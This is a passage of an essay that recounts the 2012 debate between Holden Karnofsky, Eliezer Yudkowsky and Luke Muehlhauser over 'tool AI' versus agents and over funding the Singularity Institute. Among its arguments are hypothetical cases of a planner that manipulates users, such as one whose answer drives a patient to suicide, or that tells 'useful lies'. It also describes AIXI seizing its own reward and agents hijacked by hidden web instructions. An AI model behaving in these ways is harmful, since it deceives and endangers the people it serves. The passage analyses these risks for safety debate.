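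He admitted that he had no tight argument for this figure. He quoted Wei Dai, a LessWrong reader who had compared proofs of Friendliness with proofs in cryptography, but thought the comparison made the problem look too easy. The programmers might make mistakes in turning their values into mathematics, or the values themselves might lead somewhere terrible that nobody had foreseen. Even if the values were fine, the machine might misunderstand the world in a way that did not show until it had already changed the world a great deal. In his experience, complicated plans usually failed unless people could try them, see what went wrong and adjust. This plan allowed only one attempt, and the institute's own writers said that a small error could be fatal.

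In *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'*, Yudkowsky (2012) agreed that the problem was hard and wrote that most goals that look reasonable at first would kill everybody, even if one could prove that the machine would keep them. On his account, the proof shows only that the machine's goals will stay the same while it rewrites itself, and most of the safety has to come from choosing the right goals. But he asked how Karnofsky could be 90% sure in advance that so many careful people would miss something. He argued that human wishes are complicated but not infinitely so, and that he would be fairly relaxed about the result if he had two hundred years to work and no penalty for a wrong guess. This is a good reply to the 90% figure but does little to defend the plan, because Karnofsky's complaint was that a wrong guess would be fatal.

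Muehlhauser (2012), in *Reply to Holden on The Singularity Institute*, listed more ways that an attempt to build a Friendly AI could fail. The machine's values might change when it revised its basic picture of what the world is made of, and the people able to build a Friendly AI might prefer one that made them rulers of the universe. He still thought it better to try, because an AI built without such care would almost certainly be disastrous. He concluded that this objection depended on the one about tool AI, because a 90% chance of failure counts against the institute only if people can build something safer instead.

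That inference is sound if someone will switch on an agent whatever the institute does. If nobody is about to, people can also wait, and a 90% chance of disaster is a strong reason to wait. Karnofsky did not accept Muehlhauser's reduction, and Muehlhauser later wrote that they seemed to be talking past each other.

### Tools and agents

The safer thing Karnofsky had in mind resembled Google Maps, which scores possible routes by distance and traffic, displays the best one, and leaves the driver to take it, change the settings or ignore it. Nothing in the program gives it a reason to trick the driver. He called such a system a tool and defined it against an agent by two steps:

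| | Tool | Agent |
|---|---|---|
| Step 1 | Use the existing data to work out which action would make some quantity as large as possible | The same |
| Step 2 | Show the user that action, its likely effects along the way, and other actions that scored well | Carry out the action |

Suppose a city has 30 road deaths a year and asks a planning program how to prevent as many as possible. The program considers three plans:

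| Plan | Deaths prevented each year | Other effects |
|---|---|---|
| Lower the speed limits | 12 | Journeys take longer |
| Rebuild the worst junctions | 18 | Two years of roadworks |
| Ban all vehicles | 30 | No ambulances or food deliveries |

The ban scores highest, so an agent would start to enforce it, while a tool would print the table. The mayor would notice the missing ambulances, tell the program that ambulances and deliveries must continue, and run it again, and the junctions would then score highest. The city asked for the wrong thing in both cases, but with a tool it learns this by reading the table. *Tools versus agents*, a LessWrong post about the two definitions, gives an example in which the request is to prevent human suffering and one of the plans is to kill everybody.

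Karnofsky had written the idea as a short program in an email of May 2011, which Karnofsky and Tallinn published with the rest of their correspondence. In words, his "Google Maps AGI" does this:

1. Turn the user's request into a utility function.
2. Take each possible action in turn, and predict its outcome from a fixed body of data.
3. Score the outcome with the utility function, and keep the action if it beats the best so far.
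4. Report the best action, with a display that lets the user explore its consequences.

He thought only the prediction in step 2 had to be better than what people and computers could already do. He expected somebody to achieve this by working out how humans make predictions and running the same method on faster hardware. The program contains a utility function, although he insisted that a tool has no utility that it seeks to maximise. These claims are consistent because the program uses the function only to rank actions and has no instruction to bring about outcomes that score highly.

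He also distinguished his tool from an Oracle AI, a proposed AI that only answers questions. In the discussions he had seen, an Oracle was either a hostile machine kept in a box and questioned, or a machine with a carefully designed wish to answer helpfully. His tool had no wishes, so it might misunderstand a question and rank the wrong plan first, but it would have no reason to deceive anyone. People could also use it to predict where a proposed utility function would lead before they put that function into an agent. He thought this use could make all earlier work on Friendliness redundant.

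Karnofsky thought people should expect an AGI to work this way, because nearly all software did or easily could. Watson, the IBM program that beat human champions on the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, could have listed its best guesses with their scores without answering aloud.

Karnofsky answered three objections he had heard to the idea of building AGI as a tool rather than an agent. Many people thought that AGI would come from a program rewriting its own code, and that the result would have to be an agent. He said that a tool could go through a set number of rounds of improvement and then stop, leaving a better tool. Others worried that a tool would need to go out and collect data. He said that it could recommend what to collect, and that people could drop their checks one at a time as they found them unnecessary. Others said that people would race to build agents to gain power. He answered that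 anyone reckless enough to do this would not stop to use a theory of Friendliness either.

The answer about the race is too hasty. A careful developer who believes a careless one is six months behind has a strong motive to launch an agent early, and would welcome any safety theory that already existed.

Karnofsky was especially bothered that the institute had published almost nothing on the subject. Supporters had recommended a new paper by Muehlhauser and Salamon as the clearest account of its position. The paper dismissed Oracle AI in a couple of sentences and cited another paper, which assumed that an Oracle would have goals. People also referred him to a 2008 paper in which Steve Omohundro defined an AI as a system with goals. The nearest thing to a discussion was Yudkowsky's 2008 essay "Dreams of Friendliness", in which he argued that even a machine that only answers questions needs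 goals to decide how to think. Karnofsky found this argument vague and thought it did not explain why existing programs could find good answers without becoming agents.

### A chain of conditions

Karnofsky's remaining objection was that the institute's scenario needed too many things to be true at once. He argued that a theory of Friendliness would be useful only if a machine jumped well ahead of people at everything before other developments changed the problem. Computers already outdid people at some kinds of thinking, and the number was growing steadily. As he had told Tallinn, he expected specialised programs to make the institute's work obsolete before such a machine appeared. They might also change the world so much that the original problem would be unrecognisable.

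Even if the jump came, the theory might be useless. Programmers had judged Watson by whether its answers matched those of a well-informed person, and Siri, Apple's voice assistant, by whether it helped people. In practice, "intelligent" often means doing what the programmer thinks is good. If the same holds for AGI, whoever builds one will have made it more or less Friendly in the process. Karnofsky thought it over 90% likely that the distinction between Friendly and Unfriendly goals would end up seeming nonsensical, irrelevant or unimportant. Dario Amodei had made a similar point in the 2011 call with Tallinn, saying the concepts were so vague that they most likely would not apply to what actually happened.

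The point about Watson doesn't address the institute's worry that a machine with bad goals would deliberately pass its tests. Karnofsky could reply that a tool would have no reason to do this, but his argument would then depend again on AGI being a tool.

He mentioned doubts about whether AGI was near, how powerful it would be, and whether a hostile one would attack people or bargain with them. He wrote that if these had been his only doubts, he would have found the institute's scenario likely enough to be worth investing in. On bargaining, he compared an AGI's position toward people with people's position toward mosquitoes. People are far cleverer than mosquitoes, do not care about their welfare, and would like to be rid of them in many places. Yet people have not managed to get rid of them, and might prefer an honest deal if mosquitoes could make one.

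Holden Karnofsky thought the Singularity Institute's work would most probably make no difference, and that if it made any, it would raise the risk of extinction by encouraging people to build AI agents.

### What "just make suggestions" leaves out

Yudkowsky's June 2012 reply, written with help from Muehlhauser and Carl Shulman, dealt almost entirely with tool AI. His main objection was that "just make suggestions" is an English description, and that the dangers appear only when somebody tries to turn it into a program.

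Karnofsky's program goes through every possible action. No real planner can do this, and even Google Maps has to discard most routes without examining them. Planning can be hard even when a program can check any proposed solution exactly. By Yudkowsky's account, it took about thirty years of mathematics and computing to find a method that solves every Rubik's Cube position in at most 20 moves. A planner that did better than humanity at such problems would have to do original research and write new programs. The plan it recommended would depend partly on the user's request and partly on which plans were easy for its search to generate.

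The danger of an incomplete search is that the planner may favour some plans for reasons that nobody chose or can easily inspect. Missing the best plan is not dangerous in itself, since a driver who gets the second-best route loses a minute.

The final report is harder still. Deep Blue might advise moving a pawn, but the full reason would be a tree of billions of positions. A planning AI might report that a certain DNA sequence makes a protein that cures cancer, and no human could check the claim unaided. Yudkowsky wrote that after a few answers like this, users would ask for plans they could understand, and the machine would then have to predict how people would react to what it told them.

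He borrowed an example from a commenter, Viliam Bur, to show where this can lead. A patient asks for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease. The machine confidently answers that nothing can be done and that death is near. It has predicted that the patient will despair and commit suicide, which would end the disease at no cost, so the answer scores very well. The answer also counts as an accurate prediction. If the machine scored its answers by the patient's welfare instead of by accuracy, it might tell useful lies, and if it scored them by the patient's happiness, it might talk the patient into taking drugs.

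In the LessWrong discussion *What exactly is the difference between a "tool" and an "agent"*, where Bur's example appears in a longer form, another reader objected that the machine in it is an agent. A tool, on this reader's account, would choose its answer in one step and present it in another, without shaping the presentation to produce any result. This is a good defence of Karnofsky's program, which does work that way. But if the display isn't adapted to its reader, the reader may have to make sense of Deep Blue's billions of positions. A machine that keeps adjusting an explanation until people accept it is choosing words for their effect on people, as the machine in Bur's example did. Karnofsky needed a report that was both clear and harmless, and he had not explained how to get one. The reader who defended him also conceded that the more specific the idea of a tool became, the less likely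 it was that most powerful AIs would fit it.

Yudkowsky concluded that a team building a tool would need nearly the same people as a team building an agent, just as someone who can improve sales for an orange company can do it for a banana company. The institute wanted people who could look at the equations for a proposed AI and see what it would do. He thought only such people could work out how much safety comes from passing a machine's plans through a human.

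Karnofsky claimed that software normally advises people rather than acting on its own. Yudkowsky replied that much software acts without human approval. Computers reassign their own memory, cars adjust their fuel mixture, factory robots move parts, and trading programs buy and sell within microseconds. He argued that people think of software as making suggestions because they notice only the programs that communicate with them.

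He was right about the software, and Karnofsky had no good answer. But engineers test a fuel system for years before they put it in a car, so the examples also fit Karnofsky's picture of people handing over control as they gain confidence. Together the two arguments suggest that people use programs for advice while they doubt them and let them act once checking takes more effort than it saves, which makes it less likely that AI will remain a tool.

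Yudkowsky also thought it unfair to blame the institute for neglecting tool AI, because other people favored different solutions. Ray Kurzweil thought the obvious one was to merge people with machines, Ben Goertzel and Bill Hibbard each had another, and Demis Hassabis, who was then running a young AI company, did not think the answer was tool AI either. Karnofsky accepted that the institute could not reply to every possible critic, but he thought it should have anticipated the stronger criticisms. Denis Bider and Shane Legg had described something similar to tool AI in comments under "Dreams of Friendliness" in 2008, before Legg co-founded the company with Hassabis. Yudkowsky had therefore had four years to address the idea, and Karnofsky's complaint about the institute's silence was fair.

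When a reader suggested in May that any sufficiently advanced tool is indistinguishable from an agent, Yudkowsky replied that he did not believe it. He allowed that the two might differ somewhat in safety, but thought that getting the mathematics right would not be much easier for a tool than for an agent.

### Who would stop at a tool?

Tallinn had already shown how little separates the two designs. In 2011 he asked Karnofsky to imagine a short "master" program that repeatedly asks the planner which data to send over the internet to reduce the oxygen in the atmosphere, and then sends it. The planner would only answer questions, but the two programs together would be an agent. Karnofsky agreed that adding such a loop would probably be easy, but doubted that anyone would want to. He wrote that Google Maps does not drive your car unless you connect it to the car, and called connecting it "neither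 easy nor tempting to any reasonable person".

Muehlhauser thought many people would be tempted to build agents, because agents are more powerful and therefore worth more money. If the first six teams to reach AGI are careful enough to build only tools, the seventh can still build an agent and destroy the world. This is the institute's best argument in the exchange. It holds even if Karnofsky was right about how safe tools would be, because it depends only on which kind of AI people will pay for.

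Readers made similar points under *Holden Karnofsky's Singularity Institute Objection 2*, a separate copy of that part of the post. One listed autopilots, guided missiles and pacemakers as cases where people already let machines act because of their speed or skill. Another imagined a tool that is asked for "peace on earth" and recommends a plan. Somebody presses Enter, and two years later only the crickets are left. A system administrator commenting on the original post said he routinely wrote scripts to answer a question and, once they answered reliably, let them act with as little human input as possible. He added that he had learned to do this safely only through many errors, and that his scripts still surprised him.

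Muehlhauser acknowledged that Karnofsky had not claimed that tools alone would keep the world safe. Karnofsky had proposed using a tool as a step towards a safe agent. Muehlhauser replied that a Friendly AI team might well use such tools if it could do so safely, but would still need its own experts. Their positions were fairly close, though Karnofsky thought the tool would make earlier theory worthless, while Muehlhauser thought the theory would help people use the tool.

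In response to the objection that the scenario needed too many conditions, Muehlhauser argued that the case for worrying about AI did not require a sudden leap. He gave a shorter argument: machines will eventually do most tasks because they are easy to copy and improve, they will not necessarily do what people like, research now can improve the odds, and very few people were doing that research. He added that the change could be rapid even without self-improvement. If the hardware arrives long before the right program, there may already be enough machines to run billions of copies when somebody writes it, a situation he called a "computing overhang".

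This argument is stronger than the one Karnofsky attacked, and most of what he said about sudden jumps does not refute it. But its conclusion is only that somebody should study the dangers of AI. That gives a donor no particular reason to believe in the institute's own theory of Friendliness, or to expect that a theory worked out decades early will fit the machines that people eventually build. Muehlhauser answered that a Friendly AI team would include experts in judging which research was likely to stay relevant.

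### Karnofsky's rejoinders

Karnofsky noticed that the replies had broadened the institute's mission. He had criticised a plan to work out a safe utility function without experiments, and Yudkowsky and Muehlhauser were now describing a home for experts on every approach to AI safety. He answered that the broader the mission, the more impressive the organisation had to be. A donor can check whether a group with a narrow task is qualified for it and whether anyone else is doing the same work, but has much less to check when a group aims to reduce the risk from AI in general and currently spends its time building a community.

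He also tried to make the dispute over tools more precise, in the comments under *Reply to Holden on ‘Tool AI’*. He chose AIXI, a theoretical design by the computer scientist Marcus Hutter for an ideal agent that learns from its inputs and seeks reward. Yudkowsky had praised Hutter for specifying it exactly enough to see that it would kill its users and seize control of its own reward. Supposing that somebody found an efficient approximation, Karnofsky proposed to turn it into a tool:

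1. Compute the best policy according to Hutter's equation, but leave out any code that would carry it out.
2. Print the policy in readable form, and answer questions about its effects by fixed methods that are not themselves trying to achieve anything.
3. If the policy looks destructive, change the program and try again.
4. When a policy looks safe, carry it out by other means. Automate more only after the program has reliably produced good policies.

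Yudkowsky replied that the argument fails at step 1. AIXI considers every possible program that could be generating its inputs, and those programs have no labels telling a person what they represent. AIXI can be given the goal of receiving a certain pattern of inputs, but nobody knew how to give it a goal about the outside world, even in a toy universe. He saw this as one of the basic unsolved problems of Friendly AI.

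He thought step 2 was about as hard. Every action has countless effects, so the machine has to know which of them people care about. A plan to rescue a grandmother from a burning house might destroy her music collection, and a plan to free up computer storage might overwrite everybody's music. Unless the machine knows that music matters, it may not mention the loss, and if it reports every effect, the list will never end. In the road example, a line about ambulances saved the mayor, but somebody had to know to include it in the table.

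Karnofsky answered that he had never thought AIXI itself was promising, and that ordinary programmers routinely overcame both difficulties. Google Maps does not think like a person, and most people could not understand a printout of its calculations, but its map makes the result clear. Programmers build something, look at it through such a display and improve it. He thought this was safer and faster than trying to prove a program safe before running it, and he saw no reason to develop AGI differently.

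Yudkowsky said that AI does not come from extending ordinary software, and that most AI methods are hard to understand. The winning entry for the Netflix Prize, a contest to predict which films people would like, blended 107 algorithms, and he doubted anyone could work out why it recommended a particular film. He planned to keep parts of his own AI readable to its programmers, which he expected to be perhaps 30% of the project's difficulty and possibly the point where it would fail. He complained that everybody in such debates picked a favourite comparison, as Karnofsky had with Google Maps, and reasoned from that instead of from the AI itself.

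Karnofsky suspected that the Netflix contestants had good ways of seeing what their program was doing, since they could not have refined it otherwise. He asked for examples of software where building and inspecting had failed and proof in advance was necessary. A reader suggested cryptographic code and the space shuttle's navigation software. Another pointed out that even proven cryptography can fail, because real computers leak information through heat and timing, which the proofs leave out. This supports Karnofsky's original point about Friendly AI.

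Neither man won this exchange overall. Yudkowsky showed that nobody could yet build the transparent planner, but no one convincingly answered Karnofsky's question about why AI would require proof first. Developers have since mostly done as Karnofsky expected, building, testing and adjusting systems without waiting for a proof, though these systems are as hard to interpret as Yudkowsky predicted.

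### What became of the distinction

*Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, a later essay by the long-time LessWrong contributor Gwern, credits Karnofsky with introducing the idea of tool AI but argues against relying on it. Gwern argues that tools lose out to agents because people will not want to sit between a fast machine and its task, and because a system that can choose its own actions can learn more effectively. He adds that even a system that only answers questions may steer its users towards easy questions, or towards changes that make the world simpler to predict.

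ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in November 2022, looked much like Karnofsky's tool because it answered questions and left the user to act. But its internal workings matched neither of his definitions. Developers train a language model on a huge amount of text, then on human judgments of its answers. The model does not list possible actions and score each one against a stated quantity, and nobody writes the separate prediction function that Karnofsky had imagined. The same model can be an adviser or an agent, depending on the software around it.

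In March 2023 a programmer released Auto-GPT, which repeatedly prompted one of OpenAI's models for the next step and then carried it out. This was the "master" program Tallinn had described, and it came out within months of the first widely used system that could do the planning. Auto-GPT did not work well at first. When people revisited the 2012 debate that spring, one of them was tempted to call it a draw, because AI had become much more general than Karnofsky's side had expected but was still "extremely non-agentic".

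As of 2026, that is no longer true. The companies that first offered chatbots now sell agents that write software, use computers and work in teams, often on tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. Muehlhauser's forecast about incentives has held up better than any other prediction in the exchange. The leading companies all built agents because customers wanted them, so no reckless seventh team was needed.

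Waymo, which has the same parent company as Google, runs a taxi service with the kind of driverless car that Karnofsky thought no reasonable person would connect to Google Maps. For years, the company kept people in its cars ready to take the wheel before removing them, much like the gradual handover that Karnofsky described. Such a handover is easier where failures are visible and people can learn from them.

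General agents reached the public much faster. Developers have released them without being sure of them, warning that instructions hidden in a web page can hijack them. Karnofsky had relied on ordinary caution to keep people from letting a machine act before they were sure of it.

His hope for transparent reasoning is also in some doubt. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, which gives people something like the display he wanted. But the written reasoning does not always reflect how the model reached its answer, so a clear explanation can still mislead a user.

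## GiveWell's 2012 assessment: the organization

Donors who agreed with Yudkowsky about tools still had to decide whether to fund his institute. In the second half of *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, Karnofsky argued that it was not the kind of organisation anyone should support.

GiveWell had mostly been able to avoid asking whether a charity's staff were capable of something new. It recommended charities for activities that had worked before, such as vaccination, so it could study the activity and say little about the people. GiveWell Labs freed Karnofsky to consider a charity that aimed to make superintelligent machines safe, which nobody had ever done. He had no past results to check, so he had to judge the staff. He worried that readers would find his assessment mean-spirited, but he believed the staff would rather hear the whole truth, and he meant that as high praise.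 He used only information that the institute had made public.

GiveWell declined to recommend the institute, for reasons that were Karnofsky's own. He also thought that, given how much money the institute already had, a donor would probably help its mission more by withholding money than by giving it, though he did not think it should have no funding at all.

### Arguments and endorsements

Karnofsky had read a very large share of what the institute's staff had published and found no clear answer to any of his three objections about AI. Raising awareness of the danger from AI was one of the institute's main goals, so he took the lack of clear arguments as a sign of low general competence.

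Muehlhauser agreed in part. In *Reply to Holden on The Singularity Institute*, he quoted Chris Hallquist, who had tried to write about Yudkowsky's debate with Robin Hanson and found that, even after guessing at the missing steps, he had very little to work with. "I know the feeling!" Muehlhauser wrote. He listed six documents he had worked on to make the case clearer, and blamed the remaining gaps on a lack of time and money. He said that Nick Bostrom, an unusually prolific writer, would probably need more than two years to finish a book on superintelligence, and that even the book would cover only a small part of what the two institutes had worked out in conversation. Muehlhauser also thought that the Sequences and Yudkowsky's Harry Potter fan fiction had raised more awareness than a set of precise academic papers normally would.

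He may have been right about awareness, but an outsider cannot assess arguments that exist only in conversation. A popular story also does not help someone who already knows about the danger and wants to check the reasoning.

Karnofsky also thought that claims this important, if argued well, should have won more impressive endorsements. Supporters had pointed him to Peter Thiel and Ray Kurzweil, but he had found no public statement from either man agreeing with the institute's specific views, and after watching them speak at Singularity Summits he suspected they disagreed. Thiel seemed to want faster innovation in general, which is hard to reconcile with a belief that AGI will be catastrophic by default. Kurzweil seemed to think safety would come from openness and strong institutions. Karnofsky guessed that they supported the institute because they liked the Summit or ambitious technology.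 A clear statement from them in favour of Friendliness theory would have changed his view somewhat.

Muehlhauser mostly conceded this point too. One LessWrong reader suggested that if such impressive people backed the institute without accepting its arguments, perhaps Karnofsky should as well. This reader valued the institute's work, including the Sequences, the Summit and the training camps, and added that looking for prestigious supporters almost defeated the purpose of GiveWell, because if prestige were a reliable guide, people would already be giving to the best charities. Another reader answered that a leading epidemiologist's approval of a malaria charity's methods is useful evidence, unlike a celebrity's photograph with some children. Karnofsky wanted the first kind of endorsement, and Thiel's money did not amount to that.

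### Tests it could fail

In his 2011 interview, Karnofsky had asked the staff to prove themselves with an achievement that outsiders would recognise. A year later he still saw no sign that they had set themselves a demanding test. He welcomed their strategic plan and new monthly progress reports, but the goals in them were either basic, such as designing a new website, or vague, such as publishing more papers. He also had not seen the institute admit that it had fallen short so far and explain what it would change. He thought that charities in general lack the feedback that leads to success in other fields, and that a good charity looks for it.

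Muehlhauser replied that the staff had often thought about inventions they could sell, but that most would have distracted them from the mission. He accepted the general point and said the institute should test itself wherever it could. Testing was hard for people who forecast decades ahead, because they get almost no feedback. He noted, however, that Bostrom's group at Oxford did the same kind of work and had published peer-reviewed papers and won awards. This weakens his defence, since it means the subject did not prevent the institute from earning outside recognition.

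### Rationality without proof

Karnofsky criticised people at the institute for seeming to believe they reasoned better than almost everyone else. They were about to set up a separate organisation, the Center for Applied Rationality, to teach others to reason well. He had read most of the Sequences, enjoyed them and disagreed with very little. But he compared them to pleasant essays on what makes a good basketball player, which would not show that the writer could play.

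Holden Karnofsky thought the best evidence of unusual rationality would be success, such as profitable businesses, major prizes, clear innovations, wealth or power. He took this standard from Yudkowsky, who had warned readers to be careful whenever they defined a rationalist as anyone other than the person "smiling from on top of a giant heap of utility".

Karnofsky thought the institute's unfounded confidence was already doing damage. He thought that when people rejected its arguments, the staff tended to blame those people's reasoning instead of improving the arguments. (Yudkowsky had given Alexander Kruel much the same explanation in 2010, when Kruel asked why famous scientists were not alarmed.) Karnofsky also thought the staff were too inclined to hire and listen to people who shared their assumptions, and too sure of untested theories.

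Muehlhauser answered that rationality predicts success only weakly, and only when other things are equal. He wrote that inheriting a billion dollars was a more reliable route. But he admitted that he and his colleagues had often overestimated their own rationality, and that the institute's leaders had frequently been "pretty irrational about organizational development". He helped start the new centre partly because the staff needed to improve their own reasoning.

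Karnofsky maintained that rationality strongly predicts success among well-educated people who have no trouble meeting their basic needs. Muehlhauser said that the studies he relied on had tested such people, and wondered whether Karnofsky was measuring something else. One reader thought so, arguing that psychologists mostly test for textbook errors, such as letting the spin of a wheel influence a guess about how many African countries belong to the United Nations, and that such errors are hardly anyone's biggest problem. This reader thought that LessWrong's members were good at avoiding textbook errors but made more important practical ones, which Karnofsky was unusually good at avoiding.

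That distinction explains how both men could be right, but the institute's case remains weak. A donor has little reason to pay extra for rational staff if rationality barely affects what people achieve, and can reasonably ask what the staff have achieved if it matters a great deal. Muehlhauser could have answered that rationality matters most on questions where feedback takes decades, but then outsiders would have no way to tell who is rational.

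### What the staff spent their time on

The institute said it existed to develop a theory of Friendly AI, but Karnofsky saw its staff spending most of their time on other things, such as writing LessWrong posts and running rationality training. According to the strategic plan, Yudkowsky was concentrating on popular books. The staff published little for a group of its size. Karnofsky did not think these activities advanced the theory or reached the people most likely to build an AGI.

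Muehlhauser said this criticism was easy to answer. He said a Friendly AI team would cost at least a few million dollars a year and need exceptionally able mathematicians who were worried about AI. The institute had lacked both the money and the people until very recently, so it had worked on building a movement that could supply them.

This is a coherent plan, and it matches what Yudkowsky had told a mailing list in 2003 about attracting programmers with a book. It could also justify postponing research indefinitely, because the staff could always say that the movement was not yet big enough. Karnofsky had anticipated this answer. He wrote that if spreading rationality was the main activity, testing whether the institute had any special rationality to spread mattered even more. He had enjoyed the Sequences, the Harry Potter story and the Summit, but did not think that they qualified anyone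 to manage the risk from AI. A commenter asked Muehlhauser what evidence he had that the essays and the story recruited people as well as he claimed.

Some readers wanted to fund the parts they liked. One planned to support the rationality training through the new centre and the Summit by attending it, so the institute would have to justify only its research. Yudkowsky was willing to be judged on that basis. He wrote that people should probably fund the new centre instead if his work had not convinced them that he could find good mathematical problems, and that he had never claimed to be good at managing people.

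Karnofsky also counted the 2009 theft against the institute. He praised the staff's sincerity and their preference for being right over being polite, and he liked what he had seen of the new leaders, Muehlhauser and Louie Helm. But they had been in charge for only a few months, so he judged the institute mainly on its record. He warned that when people imagine what a new charity might achieve, they think of charities they have heard of, which are usually the effective ones. A group that seems badly run will probably do worse than they expect. He would therefore have been very wary of the institute even if he had completely accepted its mission and known of nobody else pursuing it.

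Muehlhauser used a different standard of comparison. He quoted Bostrom's argument that the loss of humanity's future would be so great that preventing it should take priority over all other charitable aims. If a billion people could live on Earth for another billion years, there would be about 10¹⁶ lives of a century each. A donor who accepts this argument only has to ask which group working on the danger is best, and Muehlhauser thought his institute and Bostrom's were the two obvious candidates. Karnofsky rejected the premise and compared the institute with every charity that asks for money. He also noticed that Muehlhauser's case for putting AI first was about how much good a solution would do, not how likely a donor was to help bring one about.

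### "Even a tiny chance"

Many supporters thought the stakes were so large that this last question didn't matter. They told Karnofsky that even if the arguments were weak and the staff mediocre, a tiny chance of success was enough. On Bostrom's figures, a one-in-a-trillion chance of saving humanity's future is worth 10,000 lives on average, which would make it a bargain at almost any price.

Karnofsky called this a form of Pascal's Mugging and referred readers to his August 2011 essay on GiveWell's blog. He objected to treating a rough guess about how much good an action does on average as if it were a careful measurement, but not to trying to do the most good on average. Suppose someone can save a drowning child by ruining a $1,000 suit, but guesses wildly that spending the same $1,000 on medical research would save two lives. If they took the guess literally, they would let the child drown.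 Donors who reasoned this way would also encourage charities to seek money by announcing grand aims and keeping quiet about how the work was going.

He began by comparing two restaurants, one with three reviews that average 5 stars and another with 200 that average 4.75. Most people would trust the second, and a rule used by the beer-rating site BeerAdvocate also ranks it higher. The rule in effect gives every beer ten extra reviews at the site's average score, which was then 3.66. Applied to the restaurants, it gives the first (3 × 5 + 10 × 3.66) ÷ 13, or about 3.97 stars, and the second (200 × 4.75 + 10 × 3.66) ÷ 210, or about 4.70.

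A charity has no reviews to count, so Karnofsky asked Dario Amodei to work out the equivalent. It combines two things. One is the prior, which is what a person would expect of such a charity before seeing the estimate, and the other is the estimate itself. Each has a variance, the square of its standard deviation, which measures how far off it is likely to be. If both follow a bell curve, the best guess is their average, with each weighted by the inverse of its variance:

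best guess = (*m*/*s*² + *x*/*e*²) ÷ (1/*s*² + 1/*e*²)

Here *m* is the prior's mean and *s* its standard deviation, *x* is the estimate and *e* is the standard deviation of its error. Karnofsky's example has a prior with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and an estimate of 10, which is extremely good by the standards of that prior. The result depends on how rough the estimate is:

| Standard deviation of the error | Weight on the estimate (the prior's is 1) | Best guess | Remaining standard deviation |
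|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 4 | 8 | 0.45 |
| 1 | 1 | 5 | 0.71 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 2 | 0.89 |
| 10 | 0.01 | 0.1 | 1.00 |

In the third row, for example, the variance of the error is 4, so the estimate gets a weight of a quarter, and the best guess is (0 × 1 + 10 × 0.25) ÷ 1.25 = 2. In the last row, the estimate is so rough that it barely changes the best guess.

Karnofsky assumed that the error in a mugger's claim is always about as large as the claim itself, so a bigger claim leads to a smaller best guess. A threat to harm a hundred people should therefore move a listener less than a threat to harm one.

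This result depends mostly on the assumed error. If the error stays at 2 while the estimate rises from 10 to 100, the best guess rises from 2 to 20, so larger claims again produce higher best guesses. It is reasonable to assume an enormous error when a stranger invents a number. The institute's supporters disputed that its estimates were equally rough, and the formula cannot settle that question.

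The prior is also open to dispute. Karnofsky believed that BeerAdvocate had once used more than ten extra reviews, and that obscure beers overtook famous ones when it lowered the number. Nobody had a formal reason for choosing ten, and charities have no agreed group from which to take an average. Karnofsky admitted all this and said he trusted his intuitions more than the framework. He also explained that his prior was about how good an action is compared with other actions, not how many lives it saves. Someone might compare a one-in-ten-billion chance of saving 10³⁰ lives with an even chance of saving one, and conclude that the first is about 10²⁰ times better. They could have overestimated the tiny chance, but they could also have forgotten that the one person saved will go on to help others.

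The essay had some outside support. In *Error-Adjusted Expected Value* (Philosophy, et cetera, 2011), a philosopher welcomed it, having long doubted that a guessed probability of a futuristic catastrophe should count as much as a well-established probability of an asteroid strike. Experience with ordinary aid also suggested that such estimates were often wrong. According to GiveWell's *Maximizing cost-effectiveness via critical inquiry*, its staff had checked one of the most prominent sources of cost-effectiveness figures for aid and found major problems.

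Coverage Critic's *The Optimizer's Curse & Wrong-Way Reductions* (2019) is more sceptical of Karnofsky's adjustment, which it treats as one proposed cure for the "optimizer's curse", the tendency of the highest of many rough estimates to be too high. Muehlhauser had also written an article on how to beat the curse. A "wrong-way reduction" replaces a hard problem with a harder one. The label fits because someone who cannot estimate a charity's value is unlikely to find it easier to supply both a prior and the size of the error.

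Karnofsky did not need the formula to make this point against the institute, because its leading figures also did not argue that a tiny chance of an enormous impact justified donating. He noted that Yudkowsky and Michael Vassar had both rejected that argument, Yudkowsky also in an interview with the mathematical physicist John Baez. Muehlhauser confirmed this and wrote that the institute argued that the probability of a large impact was "not tiny". He promised a reply by Steven Kaas to Karnofsky's essays, but if the chance is not tiny, donors need a reason to think that this team has a fair chance rather than a theory of tiny chances. Karnofsky's complaints about the organisation bear directly on that.

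### A fund instead of a charity

Karnofsky thought that reducing the risk of human extinction was a promising cause for donors, and GiveWell Labs planned to look into it. He denied that an organisation deserved support just because it was the only group working on a cause. For people determined to give to this cause at once, he suggested a donor-advised fund, an account at a public charity that lets donors give money and take the tax deduction now, then recommend later which charities should receive it. One person could open a fund with "existential risk" in its name on behalf of several donors. The fund would also give the institute a reason to improve, since the money would be visibly available to any organisation that earned it.

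Muehlhauser first objected that the charity holding the account does not have to follow the donor's wishes. Karnofsky replied that Vanguard, Schwab and Fidelity all offered such accounts and were unlikely to refuse a grant to the institute. He added that anyone could easily test this. Muehlhauser looked into it and agreed.

His other, better objection was that it would be easier to reform the institute than to start a replacement, because the institute already had donors, attention, skilled people and experience running an unusual kind of charity. He granted that it also had some bad reputation that a new group would not have. If someone did create a more effective group that was just as flexible, he thought the institute should probably close and pass on its supporters and best staff.

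Another reader asked Karnofsky what kind of organisation would meet his standard for reducing AI risk in general, and how likely one was to appear within five or ten years if most of the institute's donors moved their money into funds. Muehlhauser wanted to know too. This was the right question about the proposal, because money set aside for a better charity does no good if none appears.

### The offer to read a reply

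Karnofsky could not promise to read every comment, but he offered to read and carefully consider up to 50,000 words endorsed by the institute. Either its executive director or a majority of its board had to approve the text for publication. Unlike ordinary comments, these official responses could raise or lower his opinion of the institute, so its staff had a reason to send only their best work.

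Muehlhauser used 13,940 of the 50,000 words allowed for the response. He authorised his own reply, Yudkowsky's reply about tool AI, and a long comment on recent improvements to the institute. A reader pointed out that Yudkowsky's reply still opened with a statement that it was not part of the response.

Soon after Karnofsky's post appeared, one commenter predicted that the institute could deal with his three objections about AI in fewer than 50,000 words. The commenter added that much of Karnofsky's disagreement might then shift to whether this was the right organisation to back, which 50,000 words probably would not settle. This is roughly what happened. By September, Karnofsky had thanked both men for thoughtful replies but kept his view of tool AI, and he had written that most of the remaining disagreement was about how broad the institute's mission should be and how high a standard it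 should meet.

### How LessWrong received the post

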